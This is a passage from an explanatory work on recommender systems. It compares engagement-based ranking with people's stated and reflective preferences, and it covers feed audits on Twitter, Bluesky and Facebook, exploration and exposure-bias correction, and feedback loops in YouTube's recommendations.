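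The two-selves model is about when people stop. *Recommendation and Temptation* is about which item they choose, so it suits Netflix or YouTube better than a feed where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing. It gives each option an enrichment value, which is what the person genuinely wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

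choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

The number *c*, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on enrichment when choosing. When she rates something afterwards, the same formula applies with a larger *c*, on the assumption that people think harder when they rate than when they choose. In the paper's simulations, *c* was typically about 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings. With those weights and some invented values, Lena's options one evening might look like this:

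| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Baking video | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Crash compilation | 1 | 8 | 6.25 | 2.75 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 2 | 5 | 4.25 | – |

A system that learns from clicks recommends the crashes, and one that learns from ratings recommends the documentary. But when Lena is offered the documentary, she picks up her phone instead and gets an enrichment of 2. The baking video is the best recommendation because she will choose it over her phone, and it gives her an enrichment of 6. One of the paper's authors similarly kept a Netflix DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months and returned it unwatched, then finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

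Adding the crash compilation to a page that already has the baking video reduces what Lena gets from 6 to 1. In an ordinary model of choice, an extra option can't make people worse off because they can ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar risk in pages of thumbnails. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive choice, a page of ten has a 65% chance of triggering at least one, although a longer page also gives the deliberate self more to choose from.

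The right recommendation also depends on what Lena would otherwise do. If she would otherwise go to bed, which has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, that option's choice score is 3. All three videos score higher and would keep her up, so the best page would recommend none of them. A platform using this method therefore needs to estimate how worthwhile people's other activities are, which the paper suggests doing through short surveys.

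In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, a recommender that followed this reasoning gave them more enrichment than systems based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the platform's items were better than the alternatives, the click-based system beat the ratings-based one because it kept users away from something worse. A further test used real MovieLens ratings, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks. They also treated ratings as pure enrichment and used their own fitted model to decide what the simulated viewers would choose. The method does well for people who behave as the model assumes, but we don't yet know how closely real viewers resemble them.

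### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the general difficulty. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour. They compare this to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires knowing how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water, and collecting more echoes doesn't provide that knowledge. Similarly, more clicks make it easier to predict clicks, but inferring preferences from them requires a theory of how preferences lead to clicks. The two-selves and temptation models are simple theories of this kind.

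Ranking by sixty predicted actions instead of one can still mistake impulse for preference. A weighted score can balance likes against replies because the data include both, but if what matters is whether the user is glad to have read the post, the data don't include that.

Recording several kinds of behaviour helps somewhat. Clicking on an article is more automatic than reading it to the end or commenting on it, so content that attracts many clicks and few complete reads may be worth less to users than its clicks suggest. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) treats each predicted behaviour as a combination of the item's value on reflection, a bias specific to that behaviour, random noise and the producer's efforts to manipulate users. A company can reduce the error by giving more weight to the less biased behaviours, though these are often rarer and therefore noisier. But if bias inflates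 every recorded behaviour for crash videos, any set of positive weights will still rank them too high. To correct for this, the company would need a psychological model of how people would respond if they were less impulsive than in any of the recorded behaviours, and according to *The Inversion Problem*, psychology has few models precise enough.

The paper's best evidence is a 2022 audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. The main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower for users in India, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked, the same users valued posts from friends inside and outside their own group about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, didn't show this pattern. In a separate laboratory experiment,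 time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

This fits the idea that a system trained on hasty behaviour learns to reproduce hasty choices. The survey answers are weaker evidence than they look, because few people will admit that they value a friend's posts less because of race or religion. The difference between the two Facebook systems is stronger evidence, although the systems also differ in other ways.

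*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* suggests that impulse might strongly influence what models learn because fast reactions are more frequent than considered ones, more alike from person to person and easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore tend to favour them. The paper argues for this mainly from psychology and doesn't measure it in a working recommender. If it is right, some gains on the prediction test may come from modelling people's impulses better.

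### Whether the deliberate self is the real one

These models define what is good for a person by what their deliberate self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues openly take the point of view of the long-run self and treat impulse as something that gets in the way of what the person actually wants. The mathematics neither supports nor contradicts this assumption. If Lena enjoyed the extra dashcam videos while watching them, it seems odd to value them at zero.

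Suppose each extra item gives an enjoyment of *s*, which counts toward the session's value. In the table for the two-selves model, the session with the stronger impulse has four extra items and is now worth 1 + 4*s*, while the starting session has one and is worth 4 + *s*. The two are equal when *s* is 1, the value of spending that time elsewhere. So if Lena enjoys the extra videos as much as whatever else she would have done, the stronger impulse does her no harm, and if she enjoys them more, it does her good. In the model, a stronger impulse does harm only if the extra items are worth less than the alternative, either because people don't enjoy them much or because enjoyment that a person later disowns shouldn't count in full.

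None of these writers wants to eliminate impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host, who shouldn't keep refilling the crisps but needn't ban them either. *The Inversion Problem* acknowledges that automatic responses are usually useful and can be better than deliberate ones in familiar settings. It defines "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and questions whether "true preferences" could be measured or whether the phrase has a clear meaning.

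The same paper imagines a "smart pantry" that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos but doesn't want to live without them, so he has always bought a few small bags. Because he finishes every bag, the pantry starts ordering large ones, then more of them. Buying small bags already allowed him some impulsive pleasure, and the pantry ruined that arrangement because it learned only from what he ate. This example makes a stronger case for the deliberate self than the claim that its preferences are the actual ones, because it doesn't assume the pleasure is worthless. Lena might also, on reflection, want one crash video on a Friday night, and *v* should then include what she gets from it.

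A person's deliberate self can be wrong to reject a pleasure. Someone brought up to think of television as a waste of time may regret an evening that did her good. Lena's survey answer about science documentaries was more deliberate than her clicks on crash videos, but it was wrong about her too. Still, her deliberate self has to deal with the consequences, such as being tired at work the next day. People who set break reminders for themselves also side with their deliberate selves, at least when they set them.

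*Recommendation and Temptation* says its approach isn't really paternalistic, since any recommender has to serve one self or the other. It suggests letting people choose at the start between its system and one based on engagement, and predicts that they would always choose its system if they do have two selves. That follows only if the deliberate self makes the choice. It may well do so when Lena sets up her account on a Sunday afternoon, but if YouTube offered her the same choice at half past ten on a weeknight, she might pick the engagement-based system and its crash videos.

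## What experiments show about engagement and stated preferences

In the two-selves model, a platform that follows behaviour can end up serving people's impulses. To find out how often real platforms do this, researchers need to compare what people do, or what a system trained on behaviour picks for them, with what the same people say they want. They have done this for tweets, news and rented films, and the gap varies widely with the content.

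### Ten posts from each feed

The most detailed comparison comes from Twitter, shortly before it became X. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They collected the data in February 2023 and published the final paper in 2025. A browser extension copied the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, to make a chronological feed. They left out advertisements and private posts.

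Participants then answered questions about each post, with posts from the two feeds mixed in random order. They said which emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered a post political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the author's opponents, and how it changed their view of each side.

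| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political posts | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
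| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The algorithm's posts were angrier than those in the chronological feed by nearly half a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically varied in the chronological feed. Among political posts alone, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the posts in place of the participants.

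Readers reported feeling slightly happier with Twitter's algorithm, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its rankings partly on whether people came back.

The last two rows of the table concern stated preferences. Participants could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which the researchers scored as 1, 0 and −1. The standard deviation of these scores can't be much above 1, so an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations is equivalent to moving at most about six posts in every hundred up one step, such as from "indifferent" to "yes". The deficit for political posts is equivalent to moving at most about 18 in every hundred down one step.

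People used Twitter's algorithmic feed more than the chronological one, although they barely preferred its posts overall and liked its political posts less. Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the service with the algorithmic feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023, and found that switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement.

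The audit didn't record what each participant clicked, so it compares people's wishes with the output of a system trained on engagement, not with their own behaviour. It also captured only a moment in each person's use of Twitter. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more of them were Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that it has shown them. That could make the two feeds more alike.

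About 16% of the political posts in the algorithmic feed came from the reader's political opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. Some participants may have rejected those posts because they were hostile, but others may not have wanted to hear from the other side at all, which could explain part of the result on political posts.

### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have looked like. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts each person had judged, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, these posts were less angry, partisan and hostile, and they made readers happier.

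Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce what people already believe.

This can be avoided. The method had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement, so polite posts from political opponents may have been scarce. In a variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility. The resulting feed had much less hostile content and no more posts from the reader's own side. Many posts tie because readers have only three possible answers, so a company has a lot of room to pursue other goals without overriding anyone's stated wishes.

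But nobody used either version. The researchers selected posts that people had already said they wanted, so the study can't show whether people would read such a feed for long or come back the next day.

The political result also conflicts with the Facebook audit by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which users' stated preferences showed less bias towards their own race or religion than the main feed did. Their paper, *Automating Automaticity* (2023), attributes the feed's bias to training on fast or passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post. If so, using stated preferences should reduce bias towards one's own group. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, and suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as automatically.

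That seems plausible, but people may also be more willing to tell a researcher that they don't want posts from the other party than that they don't want posts from people of another race.

### How X has changed its ranking

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten types of engagement. The code X has since published predicts about sixty, so the audit's figures describe an older system, although the new one still learns from engagement.

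In a more recent study, described in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 715 American X users completed a questionnaire about their values and let researchers collect their feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values, especially for Democrats. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, pointed to replies, which made up less than 7% of interactions but counted for much more than likes. Someone who replies angrily to a post may see more posts like it.

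Compared with the audit, this is weaker evidence of what people want to see, because they didn't say whether they wanted each post. For example, a person who values tolerance may still want to know what intolerant politicians are saying.

X also says it has since changed how it handles replies. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that a month earlier X had boosted that prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends. He was probably referring to the higher reply weight for people who follow each other, although the published increase is only fourfold. Bier claims that ragebait has fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's reporter didn't see this improvement, but one person's feed is poor evidence either way.

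### Hiding hostile posts

An experiment that removes hostile posts can test more directly whether they hold people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) ran one on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. According to Jiménez Durán's account for ProMarket, 742 people installed a browser extension, which hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks in summer 2022.

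People whose extension hid toxic content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and they saw and clicked fewer advertisements there. Across all three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. Some of the lost time went to other social networks, such as Reddit. The platforms sent these users as much toxic content as before, so the decline came from what the extension hid, not from a change in the platforms' rankings.

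Less time on Facebook doesn't show whether people were better or worse off, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,120 people. They varied the toxicity of posts and measured whether people clicked to see the comments. They also measured how much money people would want for a future task that involved reading similar posts, on the assumption that people ask for more to do something unpleasant. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click. The effect on the money they wanted was mixed, although some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure.

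These results are good evidence that toxicity attracts clicks, but only moderate evidence that people would rather avoid it. The first experiment also defined toxicity broadly. The extension hid anything that a model expected at least two in ten people to find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, so it could hide posts that most people would find acceptable. Some of the missing 9% may have been time that people were happy to spend.

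### Three feeds on Bluesky

Replacing hostile posts with other posts may have a different effect from simply hiding them. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, and reported the experiment in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked posts lower if they came from very frequent posters or were likely to be toxic, and higher if they were likely to encourage constructive discussion.

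According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement-based feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage and up to 57% more political content after the election than the chronological feed. It also contained 13% to 17% more toxic content. For the broader category of emotional, moral and group-related content, the difference was 5% before the election and 23% after it.

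Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than those with the engagement-based feed. The engagement-based feed also made people think their network was more hostile to political opponents.

However, the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how often people posted, liked or shared. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people engage more with a feed they enjoy less, though it does confirm that ranking by predicted engagement favours outrage. The researchers' ranking may have attracted less engagement than a large company's would, or it may have affected reading time instead of likes. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the result may not apply to a more mixed network.

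A larger project, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested several alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit and reported less polarization without a loss of engagement. Its browser extension could reorder, remove or add posts. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so the results mostly describe people willing to keep using it. This project and the Bluesky experiment suggest that a platform can reduce hostile content without necessarily losing users' attention, provided it has other posts to show them.

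### Films for later and films for tonight

The evidence so far about people's wishes comes at least partly from asking them, but film rentals let researchers compare two choices by the same person without a survey. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that sent DVDs by post. Customers kept a ranked list of films they wanted, had three at home at a time and paid no late fees. They made one choice when they ranked films to watch later and another when they picked which of the three discs to watch that night.

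The researchers first had 145 American volunteers rate how much each film was a "should" film, which offers mainly long-term benefits, and how much it was a "want" film, which offers mainly immediate pleasure. They subtracted the "want" rating from the "should" rating, then used features such as genre and release date to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the company's database. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning war documentary from 1942, was at the "should" end, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science fiction horror film, was at the "want" end.

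They then looked at 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006. Customers kept worthier films only slightly longer, by about 2% for a film one standard deviation closer to the "should" end. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

The order of returns shows the change of mind more directly. If a customer ranked film A above film B, had both at home and sent B back first, she had probably watched B first. Customers returned B first in 13.3% of pairs when A was the worthier film, compared with 11.3% when B was worthier. This gap of 2 percentage points fell to 1.3 after the researchers adjusted for differences between customers and in film length. The true effect may be larger, since many customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived.

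People might keep good films longer to watch them again or lend them to friends. Milkman and colleagues reply that the worthier films tended to be less popular. They also found that the difference in holding times shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that the delay wasn't part of a sensible plan. But some of those customers may have learned to stop ordering films they would never feel like watching. In that case, their behaviour was a better guide to what they wanted than their list was.

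Documentaries are the paper's standard example of a worthy film that people put off. But in its breakdown by genre, people kept them only about 1% longer than other films with similar features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They kept foreign films about 5% longer and returned science fiction about 2% sooner. So the study doesn't show that someone like Lena, who ticks "science documentaries" and watches something else, is typical.

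For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomized experiment that let some people set limits on their future screen time. The limits substantially reduced use, which is hard to explain if people were already using their phones exactly as much as they wanted. Temporary payments to cut down on social media also reduced use after the payments ended, which suggests that habit plays a part. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

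Unlike that percentage, the effect of the limits doesn't depend on the model's assumptions. But that effect concerns how long people spend, not which posts they see. Someone can want to spend less time on Instagram and still be pleased with what it shows her.

### Young adults as editors

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but they hadn't reacted to such posts significantly more often.

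In interviews, 20 participants each chose one of three imaginary users and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by how many reactions they had originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking even less than random feeds did, and ranked trustworthy sources higher. Most participants also found their own feeds more satisfying.

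The study is weak evidence of how common the conflict is. By the paper's numbers, 38 people passed the other checks, and the researchers excluded four of them because they showed no gap. The remaining 34 had reacted to low-quality news after giving it no more than one coin, but that condition was easy to meet. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, an average of just over one each, so a single reaction to a dubious post could be enough. The comparison feed also ignored personal tastes, so a feed that lost to it wouldn't necessarily lose to Facebook's real algorithm.

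Unlike the stated-preference feeds in the Twitter audit, these feeds included about as many opposing political views as the feed ranked by reactions. One participant deliberately put Fox News and CNN side by side. But the researchers had made sure to supply posts from both sides. The participants were also choosing for an imaginary 18-year-old, and it is easier to choose opposing views for someone else than to read them yourself.

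Four of the 20 people built feeds much like the one ranked by reactions. Two did so because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy news but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so their choices didn't match their stated aim.

### Why people's answers can mislead

That last problem would affect any system that asks people what they want. "Trustworthy news" is a sincere answer, but it doesn't help much if the person can't recognise such news. Other answers are less sincere, because people tend to mention accuracy and balance when an interviewer asks about values. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly to reduce this effect. In their interviews, 11 people mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy and only five mentioned entertainment, although hardly anyone opens social media only to check facts.

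People also forget what they have seen and enjoyed. The Twitter audit avoided this by showing people each post again before asking about it, but most platforms can't do that for more than a tiny share of what people see. People's wishes change too, and one of Kim and colleagues' participants pointed out that a person may feel liberal one day and something else the next.

A list of interests is likely to be incomplete even if everything on it is true. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared declared interests with clicks in a mobile news app, using records from the first half of 2026. Users had to choose categories when they joined and could change them later. For 77% of the 698 users he could compare, the category they clicked most was among those they had declared.

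Park also measured how well each user's declared categories matched her three most-clicked ones, using the Jaccard index. This divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one of them:

J = |declared ∩ clicked| / |declared ∪ clicked|

The score is 0 if the lists have no categories in common and 1 if they are identical. Suppose Lena declares food, health, science, music and local news, but clicks most on food, then crime, then sport. Only food is on both lists, out of seven different categories in total, so her score is 1/7, or 0.14. She still counts among the 77%, because the category she clicked on most was one she had declared.

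The average score was 0.23, which is less bad than it seems because declaring many categories lowers the highest possible score. If Lena's three most-clicked categories had all been among her five declared ones, she would have scored only 3/5, or 0.6. If she had declared ten, she couldn't have scored above 0.3. A low score can therefore mean that people click on things they didn't declare, or that they declare more interests than they regularly read about.

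The 77% figure overstates how closely users' declared interests match their clicks. When Park swapped the declared lists among users at random, 62% still contained the user's most-clicked category, and the average Jaccard score was 0.16. Declared interests therefore contain real information, but much of the apparent match comes from interests that many people share. A single category accounted for 69% of all clicks, so anyone who had declared it had a good chance of a match.

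Some of the mismatch has little to do with how well people know their own tastes. Many users had clicked on very few stories, and among the 175 with at least ten clicks, the average score rose to 0.31. About 65% of clicks came from headline sections, where people may open a story because it is prominent. When people clicked from a category page, their favourite category tended to have a higher weight in their profile. A click also shows only that someone opened an article, so it is an imperfect check on what they said they liked.

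### Where behaviour and wishes agree

Engagement and stated preferences conflict most clearly over political and hostile posts. Twitter users said they wanted the algorithm's political posts less than those in the chronological feed. In the experiment with toxic posts, the results showed that hostility can attract clicks without increasing people's desire to read more of it. Brady and colleagues similarly found that people enjoyed a feed with less outrage at least as much as one with more. Even for these posts, the average difference in what people said they wanted was modest, and many users presumably do want some angry political posts.

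For other content, people's behaviour matches their wishes more often. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, even though some came from accounts they did not follow. The algorithm's political posts did worse, so its other posts probably did better than the average suggests. Quickflix customers returned about 88% of film pairs in the order in which they had ranked the films. In Google's survey of video viewers, 71% had a strong interest in seeing more on a topic they had recently watched. If Lena watches sourdough videos to the end, a system that recommends another one will usually be right.

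These findings are harder to apply to Lena's dashcam videos, which are neither political nor hostile. None of the experiments asked people about gripping videos that they watch but wouldn't choose on reflection. The experiment with screen limits suggests that many people spend more time on their phones than they want to, and the film study found a small tendency to put off worthier choices, but neither shows how often a video service picks the wrong video. People in the Twitter audit also judged about twenty posts in one sitting, and such quick answers may be closer to Lena's hasty tick beside "science documentaries" than to her decision on Sunday.

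## How recommendations shape the data and the tastes they learn from

By spring, crash compilations fill most of Lena's home page and most of her viewing history. This could have happened in several ways. YouTube's model may underestimate her other interests because it stopped showing her videos about them. She may like baking as much as ever but watch crash videos because the page offers little else. Or months of crash videos may have given her a taste for them that she didn't have in the autumn.

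Her history would look much the same in each case. The system and her viewing form a feedback loop, since the system learns from what she watches and what she watches depends on what it showed her. To find out which explanation is right, YouTube would have to change the page, perhaps by putting baking videos at the top for a few weeks. If she clicked on them as often as before, her tastes probably haven't changed. If the model had predicted that she would ignore them, it was also wrong about her. More than one explanation can be true, because a model that no longer predicts an interest in baking will leave baking videos off her page.

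### How a model stops learning

Suppose Lena likes baking and gardening equally and would click on half the videos she sees about either. YouTube shows her ten of each, and by chance she clicks on six baking videos and four gardening ones. Chance alone would make the two counts differ 82% of the time. A ranker that always shows the genre with the higher click rate will now show only baking.

After 100 more baking videos and 50 more clicks, the ranker's estimate for baking has dropped from 60% to 56/110, or 51%, which is nearly right. Its estimate for gardening is still 40%, because it has shown her no more gardening videos. It will go back to gardening only if, by chance, she clicks on so few baking videos that the baking estimate falls below 40%, and the probability of that ever happening is about 15%. The ranker predicts her clicks on baking videos well, so testing it on her logged clicks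 would reveal little wrong with it.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing items the system doesn't rank first to learn more about them. If 100 of the next 1,000 videos were about gardening, Lena would click on about 50 of them, and the estimate for gardening would rise to 54/110, or 49%.

Exploration loses no clicks in this example because she likes both genres equally. If she clicked on only 20% of gardening videos, the same 100 showings would bring 20 clicks instead of 50, a loss of 6% of the 500 clicks that baking alone would have brought. If she clicked on 70% of them, the system could gain 200 clicks in every later thousand showings by switching from baking to gardening. The system can't determine beforehand which rate is correct.

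A system can reduce this problem by showing more of the genres it has least evidence about. One simple rule adds a bonus of 1/√n to each genre's click rate, where *n* is the number of times the system has shown it. After ten showings each, both genres get a bonus of 0.32, so baking stays ahead. After another 20 baking videos, ten of them clicked, baking's score has fallen to 16/30 + 1/√30, just below gardening's 0.4 + 1/√10, so the system shows gardening again.

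Exploring at random would hardly help YouTube discover that Lena sings in a choir. If there were 5,000 topics and YouTube showed her two videos on random topics each evening, it would take about seven years on average to reach choral music. It would need to explore topics that similar people like, or ask her. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, argue that an effective recommender generally has to do one or the other, because it starts with incomplete information about people's preferences. Asking wastes fewer recommendations, though people's answers can also mislead.

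### Correcting for what people saw

Most of the data comes from items the system predicted people would like. The resulting error is called exposure bias. Suppose 100 people could see a film. Fifty are fans of the genre who would give it five stars, and the system shows it to 80% of them. The other 50 would give it one star, and the system shows it to 20% of them. If everyone who sees the film rates it, the company collects 40 fives and ten ones, an average of 4.2 stars, whereas the average across all 100 people would be 3.

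The company can correct this if it knows each person's chance of seeing the film. It divides each rating by that chance, adds up the results and divides by the number of people:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (rating / chance of being shown)

Each fan's rating counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 ratings, and each of the others counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The sum is 40 × 5 × 1.25 + 10 × 1 × 5 = 300, and dividing by 100 gives the right answer of 3.

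*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) takes this method from the statistics of medical treatments, where doctors likewise don't choose at random which patients to treat. The researchers call the chance that a rating appears in the data its propensity. To test the method, they filled in the missing MovieLens ratings with a model's estimates, adjusted them to a realistic distribution, and treated the result as the truth. Then they revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly favourable ones, as happens when people mainly watch films they expect to like.

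One study compared several sets of predictions, including two that were perfect except that they gave too many films five stars. In the first set, the films wrongly given five stars deserved one star, and in the second they deserved four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, so the second set was better. An ordinary test on the revealed ratings gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better, because people had rated few of the films they hated. The weighted test recovered the true figures almost exactly.

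Checking the method on real people requires ratings of items that neither they nor a recommender chose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes the collection of such ratings from users of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service in 2006. The usual test set has 5,400 listeners, each of whom rated ten random songs. When Schnabel and colleagues trained a matrix factorization model on ratings of songs that people had picked themselves, weighting reduced its mean squared error on the random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test, in which 290 people rated coats from an imaginary online shop, weighting reduced the error from 1.20 to 1.09.

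The Yahoo result probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers estimated the propensities using 5% of the random ratings, which showed how common low ratings really are. The unweighted model didn't have this information. The coat experiment didn't need a random sample to estimate propensities, and its gain was much smaller.

Weighting can also fail altogether. If the system never shows the film to the 50 people who dislike it, they leave no ratings to weight, and the formula gives 2.5. If each of them has a 1% chance of seeing it, the estimate is right on average but very unstable. With the fans' 40 ratings held fixed, it is 2.5 if none of the others sees the film, 3.5 if one does and 4.5 if two do. The company may also get the chances wrong. If it believes that 40% of the others saw the film when only 20% did, it gives their ratings half the proper weight and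 gets 2.75. That is still much closer to the true average of 3 than the raw 4.2 is, and Schnabel and colleagues likewise found that rough propensities did better than none.

If a ranker always shows the leading genre, weighting can't correct the resulting data, because the other genre has no chance of being seen. Exploration helps by giving every item some chance of appearing, which the company knows because it set it.

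Weighting methods also usually assume that the link between people, items and ratings is stable, as *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) notes in its survey of such methods. If seeing twenty crash compilations makes Lena like the next one more, her rating of it is a poor guide to how she would have rated it without seeing the others.

### Retraining on its own effects

A model can be right about people's tastes and still narrow their choices, because people tend to pick from the top of the page. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a system keeps retraining on choices it has influenced. They used communities of 100 artificial users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user consumed one item she hadn't had before.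 She picked the one with the highest value of

what she expects to get from it × (position in the list)^−0.8

An item in tenth place keeps about 16% of its appeal, so a user will take the top item unless she expects the tenth to be more than six times as good.

Chaney and colleagues tested four common kinds of recommender, including matrix factorization and a list of the most popular items. For comparison, they added a random recommender and an ideal one based on everyone's actual tastes. They paired each user with the person the system rated most similar to her and measured how much their histories overlapped. Similar people would share some items even with ideal recommendations, so they looked for overlap beyond that level.

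When a system trained only once, its users became slightly too similar and then drifted back. When it retrained after every round, the excess similarity kept growing, but users didn't benefit correspondingly more from the items. This happened with every method except random recommendation. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose histories had grown most like their neighbours', perhaps because their tastes didn't fit the patterns the model had learned. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the similarity and made the recommendations more useful.

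Since tastes were fixed, the simulation shows that retraining can change behaviour without changing what anyone likes. It can't show how large the effect is on a real service, where people also search, follow links and get bored. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) describes another simulation, in which repeated use of a news recommender increased polarization, although calibrated lists slowed the increase.

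Some field evidence suggests that recommendations make shoppers' purchases converge. *More of the Same*, by Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, describes a randomized experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which personalized recommendations reduced the overall diversity of sales, especially when they came from collaborative filtering. Overall diversity can fall even when each shopper buys a wider range of things. If ten people who would each have bought a different book all buy the same two instead, each buys more books than before, but the shop sells two titles instead of ten.

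### Bots that follow YouTube's suggestions

Research on whether YouTube's recommendations narrow what people see has mostly looked at political content, and early results conflicted. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) covers an audit with 100,000 automated accounts that found a "filter bubble", in which people see mostly content that matches their existing views, especially for right-leaning accounts. It also covers an analysis of 800 political channels that found the recommendations favoured mainstream and neutral content.

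An audit that only follows recommendations can't show what people would have watched if they had followed them less. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had four bots watch the same 60 videos that a real person had watched. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one always chose the top suggestion beside the current video, one chose at random from the suggestions there, and one chose at random from the home page.

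The researchers did this for 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the most partisan ones. The recommendations also didn't become more extreme as the bots followed them further. A separate test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

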